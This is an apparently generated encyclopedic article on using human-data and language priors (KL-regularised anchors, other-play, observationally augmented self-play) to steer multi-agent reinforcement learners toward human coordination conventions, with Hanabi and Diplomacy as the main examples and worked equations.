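# Human-data and language priors for steering agents toward the conventions people prefer

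## Why agents trained with copies of themselves adopt conventions people do not share

Human-data and language priors are techniques for steering artificial agents, which are programs that observe a situation and pick an action, toward the ways of coordinating that people already use. Many shared tasks have several equally good but incompatible solutions, so an agent can learn one perfectly and still be useless to a human partner who uses another. For example, traffic flows equally well whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right. A simulator that rewards arrivals and penalises crashes favours neither side, so whether an agent trained in it learns to drive on the left, as British roads require, is a matter of chance.

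In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained ten agents together to move about a grid, and repeated the training 20 times. Each agent saw only its own surroundings. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 5 for running into another agent and lost 0.1 for hitting a wall. In some runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Agents did well with those they had trained with, but an agent placed with nine from a run that used the other side earned less. In a different task, a speaker used 20 initially meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. A code needs only one symbol per landmark, so 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes work equally well, and a speaker and listener from separate runs could not communicate. Agents from separate runs match by chance fairly often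 when there are only two possible conventions, but almost never when there are thousands.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its total reward. In *self-play*, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself as the other players. *Cross-play* tests an agent with partners it did not train with, often agents from another run of the same algorithm with a different random seed. A set of policies, one per player, is an *equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing only its own policy. For drivers, everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria. A *convention* is one of several possible equilibria, which works if everyone follows it and fails if people mix it with another.

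### Where self-play is safe and where it is not

Self-play has a very good record in chess, Go and poker, whose two-player forms are zero-sum, meaning that one side wins what the other loses. In a finite game of this kind, the first player can guarantee itself an average payoff *v* whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold the first player to *v*. At any equilibrium, both players do so. If the first player's policy comes from one equilibrium and the second player's from another, the first still gets at least *v* and the second still concedes at most *v*, so the payoff is again *v*. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, call such equilibria interchangeable. An eccentric style is therefore no disadvantage in Go, because the guarantee holds against every opponent, including people who play nothing like the program.

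This argument fails in coordination games. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right, but if each driver follows a different equilibrium, both earn 0. A driver acting alone can guarantee an average of at most 0.5, by tossing a coin.

More computing power does not help, because the reward contains no information about which conventions people use. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent that learned from scratch to cooperate over a free-text channel would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long it trained. They also note that self-play has succeeded beyond its formal guarantee in six-player poker, but that game is highly adversarial, and the problem arises when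 players gain by matching each other's habits.

### Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy

Much of the evidence on human-like priors comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers in this area mostly study in its two-player form. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one rank in their partner's hand. Discarding a card or finishing a stack restores one token. The players lose one of their three lives if either plays a card that is not next in its colour's stack.

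The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives. This rule makes a large difference to averages. Bard and colleagues, who proposed Hanabi as a research benchmark, point out that the rule comes from the published game, while much of the earlier research let teams keep their points. Three papers also score such games as 0: *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023), and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), in its benchmark.

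Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards the players need to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than the colour or rank they name. Hu and Sadigh describe a common arrangement among experienced players, in which a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "save this card". Swapping the two meanings works just as well, but if partners follow opposite versions, one will play a card that the other wanted to save.

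Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this problem among programs by training twelve agents with SAD, a leading self-play method of the time, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when playing with each other. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

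Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players, each starting with three or four units, fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players issue orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring space, support another unit's hold or move, or take part in a convoy across water. In the *no-press* version the players cannot talk, so they signal only through their orders. If the game ends in a draw, a player with *C* centres scores *C*² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

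Players need temporary alliances to make progress, and a support order has no effect unless it exactly matches the order it supports. Two players who would both gain from attacking a third must still agree, without talking, on which of them attacks and which supports.

### An agent that was strong only among its copies

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play this game with no human data. At each position in its practice games, a neural network proposes plausible sets of orders for every player. A search then computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates one turn ahead, and the agent plays its part in that equilibrium. The outcome is used to train the proposal network and a second network that estimates how good a position is. Because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, an extra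 step looks for strong ones that the proposals missed.

DORA also trained on a zero-sum two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and victory condition. In this variant, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a statistical correction to reduce noise.

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. DipNet is a network that imitates recorded human play, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. Both serve here as *human proxies*, programs that stand in for human partners in a test. A third agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, learned by a self-play method close to DORA's, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to generate candidate orders.

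| The one agent | The six others | Score of the one (14.3% is par) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA, another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of any agent share habits that a lone outsider lacks, so SearchBot's 1.1% is weaker evidence than it may seem. The match between the two DORA runs is better evidence. The runs differed in random seed, so neither agent should be much stronger than the other, yet each scored far below par among copies of the other. Incompatible conventions would lower both scores, whereas a gap in skill would raise one of them.

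DORA beat par among six human-like DipNets, but SearchBot did more than twice as well there. HumanDNVI-NPU's results suggest that where training starts largely determines which convention an agent adopts. All of these partners were programs, so the results apply to human players only as far as the imitations resemble them.

### Removing tie-breaks, or adding people's own

When several options earn the same reward, agents trained by self-play settle on one by chance. One remedy is to train agents that do not rely on these chance choices, so that agents trained separately can still coordinate. The other is to give agents the preferences people use to choose among equally rewarded options.

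The best-known method for removing these conventions is other-play, from the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues. Suppose two strangers choose among ten levers and each earn 1 point if they pull the same one. They cannot tell the levers apart, so they can only guess, for an expected 0.1 points each. If a match on one of the levers is instead worth 0.9, the strangers should choose that lever, because it is the only one both can single out. Self-play agents never settle on it, because any other lever earns more with a partner who trained alongside them. To get the strangers' result, other-play maximises the average of $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$, where $J$ is the team's expected reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from all those that leave the game unchanged. An agent that depends on a particular label therefore loses reward during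 training. In Hanabi, the relabellings shuffle the five colours. Other-play raised the cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32 while their self-play score stayed at 23.93, and a version with an additional training task reached 22.07 in cross-play. Twenty members of a board-game club then averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, under scoring that let teams keep their points after losing all three lives.

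Other-play needs someone to specify the game's symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of them. Other-play also leaves some conventions in place. Colours and ranks play different roles in Hanabi, so no relabelling exchanges them, and shuffling the colours does not settle whether a colour hint means "play" or "save". One of the other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Where the options are symmetric, removing the conventions leaves the agents with nothing to agree on, a limit that *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also raises. With ten equal levers, the expected score is still 0.1. People in that position use shared context from outside the game, as in Thomas Schelling's puzzle of where to look for a friend you have lost in New York. Hu and colleagues designed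 other-play for a setting that assumes there is no such context.

Removing these conventions is natural when the partners are other machines, such as cars from different firms, whose makers can agree on a training method but not on a policy. General progress in AI has recently made coordination between such machines much easier on some benchmarks. But *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between language models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light bulb. Gemini 3 Pro lit the bulb for a cat, GPT-5.2 read a lit bulb as a dog, and each model's reasoning described its choice as the usual or natural one.

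In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had newer language models write policies as code and refine them through practice runs. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with themselves and 36 in cross-play, while programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 in cross-play. But the researchers still gave the models a written description of human conventions in Hanabi to get policies that followed them.

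Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found direct evidence that expert human play contains conventions that agents trained without human data have missed. For every card played in a set of Hanabi games, they computed the exact chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and compared this with the actual failure rate. People failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. The comparison agents came from off-belief learning, which trains agents in successive levels. The lowest level takes hints literally, and each higher level may read more into them.

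The top level had a margin of 21.7 points, although it scored 24.16 against an average of 18.52 in the human games. Much of the human excess came from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, which no level learned to exploit. The human games come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the result describes taught play more than casual play. Still, an outsider would have to be told or shown these conventions.

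To break ties the way a group of people does, an agent needs some evidence of what they do, and the group must be fairly consistent. In the traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a term to the training objective that favoured agreement with recorded actions from the group the agent would later join. Twenty recorded actions, two per driver, were enough to put the agent on that group's side of the road. That is far too few to learn driving from, but the agent already learned to drive from the reward and needed the data only to choose a side.

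The same method worked in a hunting game where two agents could safely gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play did not produce the convention of hunting together in any run, but training with recordings of hunters often did.

In larger games, researchers usually take a big archive of human play as evidence and apply *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning of a policy that predicts what people did in recorded situations. Where no archive exists, Hu and Sadigh instead ask a language model which actions fit a written instruction. Both methods produce an *anchor policy*, written τ, which stays fixed while the agent learns.

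An agent could play the cloned policy, mistakes included. Or it could take the clone as its partner and learn a *best response*, the policy that earns the most reward with given, fixed partners. Hu and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that this would be optimal if the clone were a perfect model of people, but in practice reinforcement learning tends to overfit to the clone's flaws. The agent could also pursue reward while being penalized for straying from the anchor.

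Such a charge needs a measure of straying, and the standard one is the *KL divergence*:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The sum runs over the available actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it changes if π and τ trade places. Suppose recorded drivers keep left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, while the agent does each half the time. Then

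$$D(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

$$D(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

The value 1.61 is large because the agent spends half its time doing something people hardly ever do. If the agent instead always keeps left, $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ drops to about 0.01, while $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ becomes infinite because people occasionally do something the agent never does. A penalty on $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ therefore works well as a tie-break, because it lets the agent commit firmly to one of the things people do and heavily penalizes doing what they avoid. Bakhtin and colleagues use this direction in their 2022 work on Diplomacy, with a weight λ that sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify leaving the anchor.

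## How a penalty for leaving a prior selects one convention

Suppose an agent faces a single decision, and let $Q(a)$ be the reward it can expect from action *a*, given how everyone else behaves. An agent that pays for leaving the anchor τ chooses the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The *regularisation weight* λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence from the anchor. The anchor has no effect when λ is zero, and the agent copies it when λ is very large.

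### What the penalty does to a single decision

The problem has an exact solution. Since $Q(a)$ equals $\lambda \ln e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the reward and the penalty fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}$$

The terms $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ do not generally sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, gives a policy:

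$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

The comparison between two actions is simpler still, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln \frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)} + \frac{Q(a) - Q(b)}{\lambda}$$

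If both actions have the same value, the last term vanishes and the agent chooses between them in exactly the anchor's proportions. The size of λ makes no difference to this, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which is mainly about training language models. In principle, then, even a slight penalty is enough to make the agent favour the more common convention, though not to make it follow that convention every time. If recorded drivers keep left 99% of the time and both sides of the road have the same value, the agent also keeps left 99% of the time.

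When the values differ, action *b* becomes more likely than *a* once its advantage exceeds $\lambda \ln(\tau(a)/\tau(b))$. With λ = 0.1, driving on the right would have to be worth 0.1 × ln 99 ≈ 0.46 more than driving on the left. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this formula on a toy problem with two good outcomes, worth 0.75 and 1. Their anchor favoured the lower-valued outcome by almost seven to one, so the formula predicts a switch at λ ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the preference switched between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

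A very weak penalty, however, makes the choice of convention sensitive to small errors in Q. With λ = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the better action by $e^{100}$, which is more than $10^{43}$. Agents can only estimate Q, from practice games or search. If their errors are much larger than λ, they will outweigh the anchor even between equally good conventions. So λ should be large compared with these errors and small compared with the differences in reward that matter.

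If the anchor is uniform, giving each of *n* actions probability 1/*n*, the divergence equals ln *n* minus the entropy of π, which measures how evenly π spreads its choices. Penalising divergence is then equivalent to rewarding randomness, and the solution is π(a) proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. When every player responds to the others in this way, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, which economists use to model people who make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more payoff. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes its human-anchored objective as a generalisation of this equilibrium. A uniform anchor contains no information about whether people drive on the left or the right, so the human version needs an anchor that includes this information.

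### The other KL direction, and actions people never take

An agent could instead pay for the reverse divergence, $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$. At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever the agent puts it. That condition makes $Q(a) + \lambda\tau(a)/\pi(a)$ equal to a constant, α, for every action the anchor allows, so

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\, \tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

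where α is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Grill and colleagues (2020) give both solutions in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They show that the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, approximately solves the $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ version.

Both directions keep the anchor's proportions between equally good actions, but they differ in how quickly they reduce the probability of a worse action. Suppose the anchor gives A a probability of 99%, B is worth 1 more than A, and λ is 0.1. Under $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, the probability of A falls to 0.4%. Under $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, it falls only to 9.9%, because the penalty rises steeply as the agent abandons something people do often. The agent therefore keeps more human behaviour under $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, including human mistakes.

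The difference is starker when the anchor gives an action zero probability. Under $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, any use of that action makes the penalty infinite, so the agent never takes it, however high its reward. $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ has no penalty term for the action itself. Suppose people always choose A, which has reward 0, and never choose C, which has reward 1. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays C 90% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues note this property for language models. For conventions, $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ may not stop an agent from using a signal no person has ever used, if that signal has a slightly higher reward.

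Neural networks usually end in a function that gives every action some probability, so exact zeros are rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that with such an anchor, every action also has some probability in the solution. A very small anchor probability discourages an action but doesn't rule it out, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. An action with an anchor probability of one in a million needs an advantage of about 13.8λ to become as likely as one with an anchor probability close to 1.

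Near-zero probabilities can still disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a test with a cloned policy over continuous actions, such as motor settings. The researchers fixed the policy's average action at a level that earned 60% of the best possible reward, then reduced the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and the training updates became extremely large, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. An anchor should therefore spread its probability widely where there is little human data. The convergence guarantees for Jacob and colleagues' search algorithm also depend on the anchor's smallest probability, and are vacuous if it is zero.

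GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible policy can keep several options or only one whether the penalty is $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ or $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, depending on λ, the rewards and the anchor. They argue that the common rule of thumb, in which the first penalty makes an agent commit to one option and the second makes it cover them all, applies when the policy is too simple to match its target. Jacob and colleagues used both penalties in different games and did not find the choice critical.

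### When both players respond to each other

In a game, Q depends on what the partner does, and the partner may be learning too. As an illustration, let two players each choose A or B, earning 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both have an anchor that puts 0.6 on A. If the partner chooses A with probability *p*, then A is worth *p* and B is worth 1 − *p*. In a *regularised equilibrium*, each player's policy is the best answer to the other's, with the penalty included. Here both players must have the same *p*, because a player who leaned further towards A would need a partner who leaned further still. The equilibria are therefore the solutions of

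$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \ln 1.5 + \frac{2p-1}{\lambda}$$

The table gives the probability of A at each solution. The tipping point is an unstable solution. Players who keep responding to each other end up at A if they start above it and at B if they start below it.

| λ | Solution leaning to A | Tipping point | Solution leaning to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | none | none |
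| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.475 | below 0.001 |

At λ = 0.5 the only solution is *p* ≈ 0.87, well above the anchor's 0.6, because each player's lean towards A makes A more rewarding for the other. A player deciding alone would only match the anchor.

When λ is below about 0.335, there is also a stable solution in which both players mostly choose B. If λ is 0.1 and both players start with a 40% probability of choosing A, that probability falls to 17% in their next responses and 0.2% in the ones after that. If they start at the anchor instead, it rises to 92% and then to more than 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore leaves both conventions stable and selects between them mainly through where learning starts. If the players' shared starting probability were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they would end up at B 47.5% of the time,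 only slightly less than the 50% without an anchor.

An anchor that favors A more strongly gives it more protection. If the anchor puts 99% on A, the rival solution appears only below λ ≈ 0.12, and at λ = 0.1 the tipping point is about 0.20. But for any anchor that gives both options some probability, the tipping point returns to 0.5 as λ approaches zero.

The same pattern holds in other games. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) analyses two-player, two-action coordination games. With a uniform anchor, these games have several quantal response equilibria when λ is low and only one when λ exceeds a critical value. According to *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), a standard model of trial-and-error learning converges to a single equilibrium in any finite game if λ is high enough.

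Players may also leave the anchor's preferred convention for one with a higher payoff. If matching on B has a payoff of *b* instead of 1, a player whose partner follows the anchor expects 0.6 from A and 0.4*b* from B. Once *b* exceeds 1.5, B is the best response to the anchor, and players who start there with a weak penalty move to B. With an anchor of 99% on A, B becomes the best response only if *b* exceeds 99. So players can stay with a convention that nearly everyone follows even when the alternative is much better, as a newcomer needs to do if the group won't change. An anchor based on a split population gives the newcomer much weaker guidance.

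Keeping λ high also makes the players match less often. At λ = 0.5, each player still chooses B 13% of the time, so they match in only 77% of games when they could match in all of them. One way to avoid this is to start with a strong penalty and weaken it gradually. At λ = 0.5, the players converge to choosing A 87% of the time from any starting point, and as λ falls they follow the solution that favors A until they almost always choose A. With unequal rewards, they still end up choosing A as long as the reward for B is less than 1.5.

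*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes the equivalent path for a uniform anchor. The path starts with every player choosing at random and leads to one particular equilibrium, so it can be used to choose among equilibria. With a human anchor, the path starts from what people already do.

### Why zero-sum games are easier to steer

Most recent theory on KL penalties in games concerns two-player zero-sum games, which don't have tipping points under such a penalty. When both players change their policies at once, one player's gain in payoff is the other's loss, so the payoffs cancel when the two players' incentives are added, and only the penalties remain. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses this cancellation to show that the penalised game is *strongly monotone*, which rules out a second equilibrium at any positive λ. In the matching game, the two players' incentives reinforce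 each other, so the penalty must be strong enough to overcome them. Setting λ = 0.5 is enough for any anchor.

In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) tests whether one can choose an equilibrium by choosing the anchor. The experiments use the family of methods behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego at master level. In one test game, three-card Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the jack, the lowest card, at any rate from zero to one third without leaving equilibrium. Leal found that learning settles near the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the anchor. Across five small games, the result missed the requested equilibrium by an average of 0.007 in probability.

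The starting policy did not affect where learning ended. When the policy began with a bluffing rate of 5% and the anchor was at 30%, learning ended at 30%. With the two values exchanged, it ended at 5%. In the matching game under a weak penalty, the starting point did matter. The results differ because any blend of two equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game is also an equilibrium, so learning can move from one to another without loss. In the matching game, drivers who switch from left to right have to pass through a stage in which they crash into each other.

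These anchors were equilibrium policies, which a policy cloned from people almost never is. Leal also tried fixed anchors that were not equilibria. In Kuhn poker, lowering λ from 2.0 to 0.35 reduced the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses from 0.25 to 0.085, which is still more than the game is worth to the player it favours (1/18, or about 0.056). At λ = 0.25, learning became unstable.

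Leal's remedy is to reset the anchor to the agent's current policy at regular intervals. The original preference mostly survived these resets. With the most frequent resets, anchors at bluffing rates of 3% and 30% led to final rates of 7% and 32%. The method was less reliable near the edge of one game's set of equilibria, where a target of 0.32 produced 0.19. All the games were tiny, with at most 12 distinct situations where players make decisions, and Leal computed payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from play.

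For games with more players and mixed motives, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) studies two kinds of regularised equilibrium, one in which players choose independently and one in which they may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. It evaluates a learned policy by how much players could gain by deviating from it. This is a sensible measure of stability, but an agent can't use it to choose which side of the road to drive on, because nobody gains by deviating from either convention.

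### Adding recorded actions to self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method of adding recorded actions to the training objective, which they call *observationally augmented self-play*, applies the same idea without a separate anchor policy. Let $\mathcal{D}_i$ be the records for agent *i*, each of which pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the existing group took there. The agent maximises

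$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \ln \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $J_i$ is its expected reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the other agents. The published formula has a sign error: it adds the data term to the negative of the reward, so that one of the two terms would pull the wrong way. The rest of the paper makes clear that the agent should raise both.

The data term amounts to a penalty on $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, where τ is the group's policy, because with many records the average of $-\ln \pi_i(a \mid s)$ approaches that divergence plus a constant the agent cannot change. But the penalty applies only in recorded situations. Elsewhere, the agent relies on the reward and on what its network generalises from the records.

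Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that data help under a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to a best response to the other's current policy. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting policies from which this process ends at that equilibrium. The data affect only the learner's starting policy, replacing its random starting action with the group's action wherever a record shows what the group does.

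The theorem requires *strategic complements*, which means that when one player matches an equilibrium in more situations and changes nothing else, the other player's best response moves closer to that equilibrium or stays equally close. If the game has this property and the process always converges, then data from an equilibrium never shrink its basin, and there is at least one record that enlarges it on its own.

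The proof that the basin never shrinks compares two starting policies. The first leads to equilibrium E in *k* steps. The second is the same policy after the learner has added the data, so it starts at least as close to E. Strategic complements keep it at least as close at every step, so it also reaches E within *k* steps. The proof that the basin can grow starts with a policy outside the basin and replaces its actions with E's, one situation at a time. The last replacement produces E, so one of the replacements must have brought the policy into the basin. Adding a record of that situation to the data would have the same effect.

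The theorem covers two players, equilibria without randomisation, and data that affect only the starting policy. It does not establish how many records a real task needs. A neural network's actions also can't be overwritten one situation at a time, because training it on 20 situations changes what it does in others. The records generalise well only after the network has learned how the game works. The practical method therefore keeps the data term throughout training.

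This departure from the theorem has a risk, which Lerer and Peysakhovich illustrate with five agents who choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. In the original game, the agents are in equilibrium when all five choose A or all five choose B. If a constraint forces one agent to choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. Each of the four earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching to A. The fifth earns nothing and would do better with B, but the constraint prevents it from switching. A constant penalty could create similar equilibria.

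Reducing λ towards zero during training removes any equilibria that the penalty adds, so only the game's own equilibria remain by the end. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at 1 in their experiments, but their agents still learned policies that fitted the groups they joined. Any added equilibria therefore probably had small basins of attraction.

### Three tests with small amounts of data

The existing groups in these experiments were programs trained beforehand, and the records came from their play. In the traffic game, 20 records were enough to settle which side to drive on, but agents still had to learn to drive from the reward. At first they learned never to move, because standing still avoided collisions, so the researchers raised the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes.

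In the communication game, a speaker's symbols guide a listener to a landmark, and both players get a higher reward the closer the listener gets. The game separates knowing a convention from having the skill to use it. Over 135 training runs, behaviour cloning produced a good speaker, which needs to learn only three pairings of symbol and landmark. Cloning failed badly for the listener, which must also learn to navigate. With fewer than 1,024 records, the cloned listener's scores were too low to fit on the published graph. Augmented self-play reached high scores with relatively few records, because the listener could learn to navigate from the reward and needed the records only to learn what the symbols meant.

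In the hunting game, a version of the Stag Hunt, hunting together is a better convention than gathering plants. The two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid for 100 rounds and must reach the stag at the same moment to score from it. In a single choice between hunting for 5 points and taking a plant for 1, hunting would have the higher expected score if the partner hunted more than one time in five. On the grid, untrained agents seldom arrive together, so the hunting equilibrium has a small basin of attraction, and agents learn to gather plants before hunting becomes worthwhile.

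Self-play never reached the hunting equilibrium, so Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the hunting partners under different rewards, with nothing for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. New agents then trained under the original rewards with a moderate number of records from these hunters. When paired with a hunter, the new agents earned almost as much as two hunters trained together, and more than two ordinary self-play agents earned with each other. The records led training to a better equilibrium that it would otherwise have missed, which is more than breaking a tie between equally good ones.

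All three tests assume that the group has settled on one equilibrium and that the records come from it. People are less consistent than this, and the tests do not show what happens when the records mix two conventions.

### Learning from actions without their context

Augmented self-play needs records of both what someone did and the situation they were in. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) argues that the situation is often hard to record. A full record of an English driver's situation might have to include the view in the mirrors and even how busy the driver's mind was. Yet a French visitor can learn to keep left just by noticing that everyone else does.

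Their method adds a third term to the training objective. The first two use the reward and a few records that pair situations with the group's actions or messages. The third uses a large collection of the group's actions or messages without the situations they came from. A second network, the adversary, is trained to distinguish these from the agent's outputs, and the third term favors outputs that the adversary mistakes for the group's. Over time, the overall mix of the agent's outputs comes to match the group's.

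Matching the mix can rule out many policies. Suppose there are ten equally common situations and two actions, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If the group takes each action half the time, 252 policies have the right mix. If it takes one action in nine of the ten situations, only 10 do. If it always keeps left, only one does. The collection is therefore more useful the more lopsided the group's behaviour is.

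Tucker and colleagues compared the adversarial method with behaviour cloning and augmented self-play on three tasks. In the first, a speaker guides a partner to a target by sending messages of 128 numbers. The adversarial method had 4,096 messages without context. It did significantly better than the other two methods when all three had two, three or four paired records.

In the second task, the convention was the code that one network used to compress images of handwritten digits, which another network's decoder had to read. With 32 paired examples, the adversarial method rebuilt the images almost as well as a network using its own code. In the third task, three agents with different ID numbers had to pull three levers in the order of those numbers. The adversarial method did significantly better than the others on this task with four, six and eight paired records. On each task, for at least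 one number of paired records, it matched what the other methods achieved with twice as many.

A penalty for leaving a prior still needs some paired records to select the right convention. Without any, the digit network arranged its codes in clusters shaped like the original ones but attached them to the wrong digits. In a version with two-number codes, it took eight paired examples to correct this. The speaker task showed a similar ambiguity with zero or one paired record. The overall mix of messages shows which signals a group uses, but not what they mean. In Hanabi, an agent could match how often people give colour and rank hints and still swap the meanings "play" and "save".

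If the collection of unpaired actions is too small, the adversary can push the agent to copy an unrepresentative mix. With only one recorded action, it would push the agent to take that action everywhere. Tucker and colleagues ran into this problem early in development. The warning sign was that the agent fooled the adversary while its reward in self-play fell. They fixed the problem by collecting more unpaired data and giving the adversary less weight.

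## Learning the prior from human play, and how much data it takes

To build an anchor τ by behaviour cloning, researchers look for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable, a criterion known as *maximum likelihood*. In practice, they train a neural network to minimise

$$L(\tau) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \tau(a \mid s)$$

where each record in the archive $\mathcal{D}$ pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that someone took there. Like the data term in augmented self-play, this loss amounts to a KL penalty, here $D(h \,\|\, \tau)$, where $h(a \mid s)$ is how often people in situation *s* choose each action. An ideal clone therefore reproduces the whole mix of human choices, including the rare ones. In chess or Hanabi, though, most positions after the opening occur only once, so the network has to estimate the mix from similar positions.

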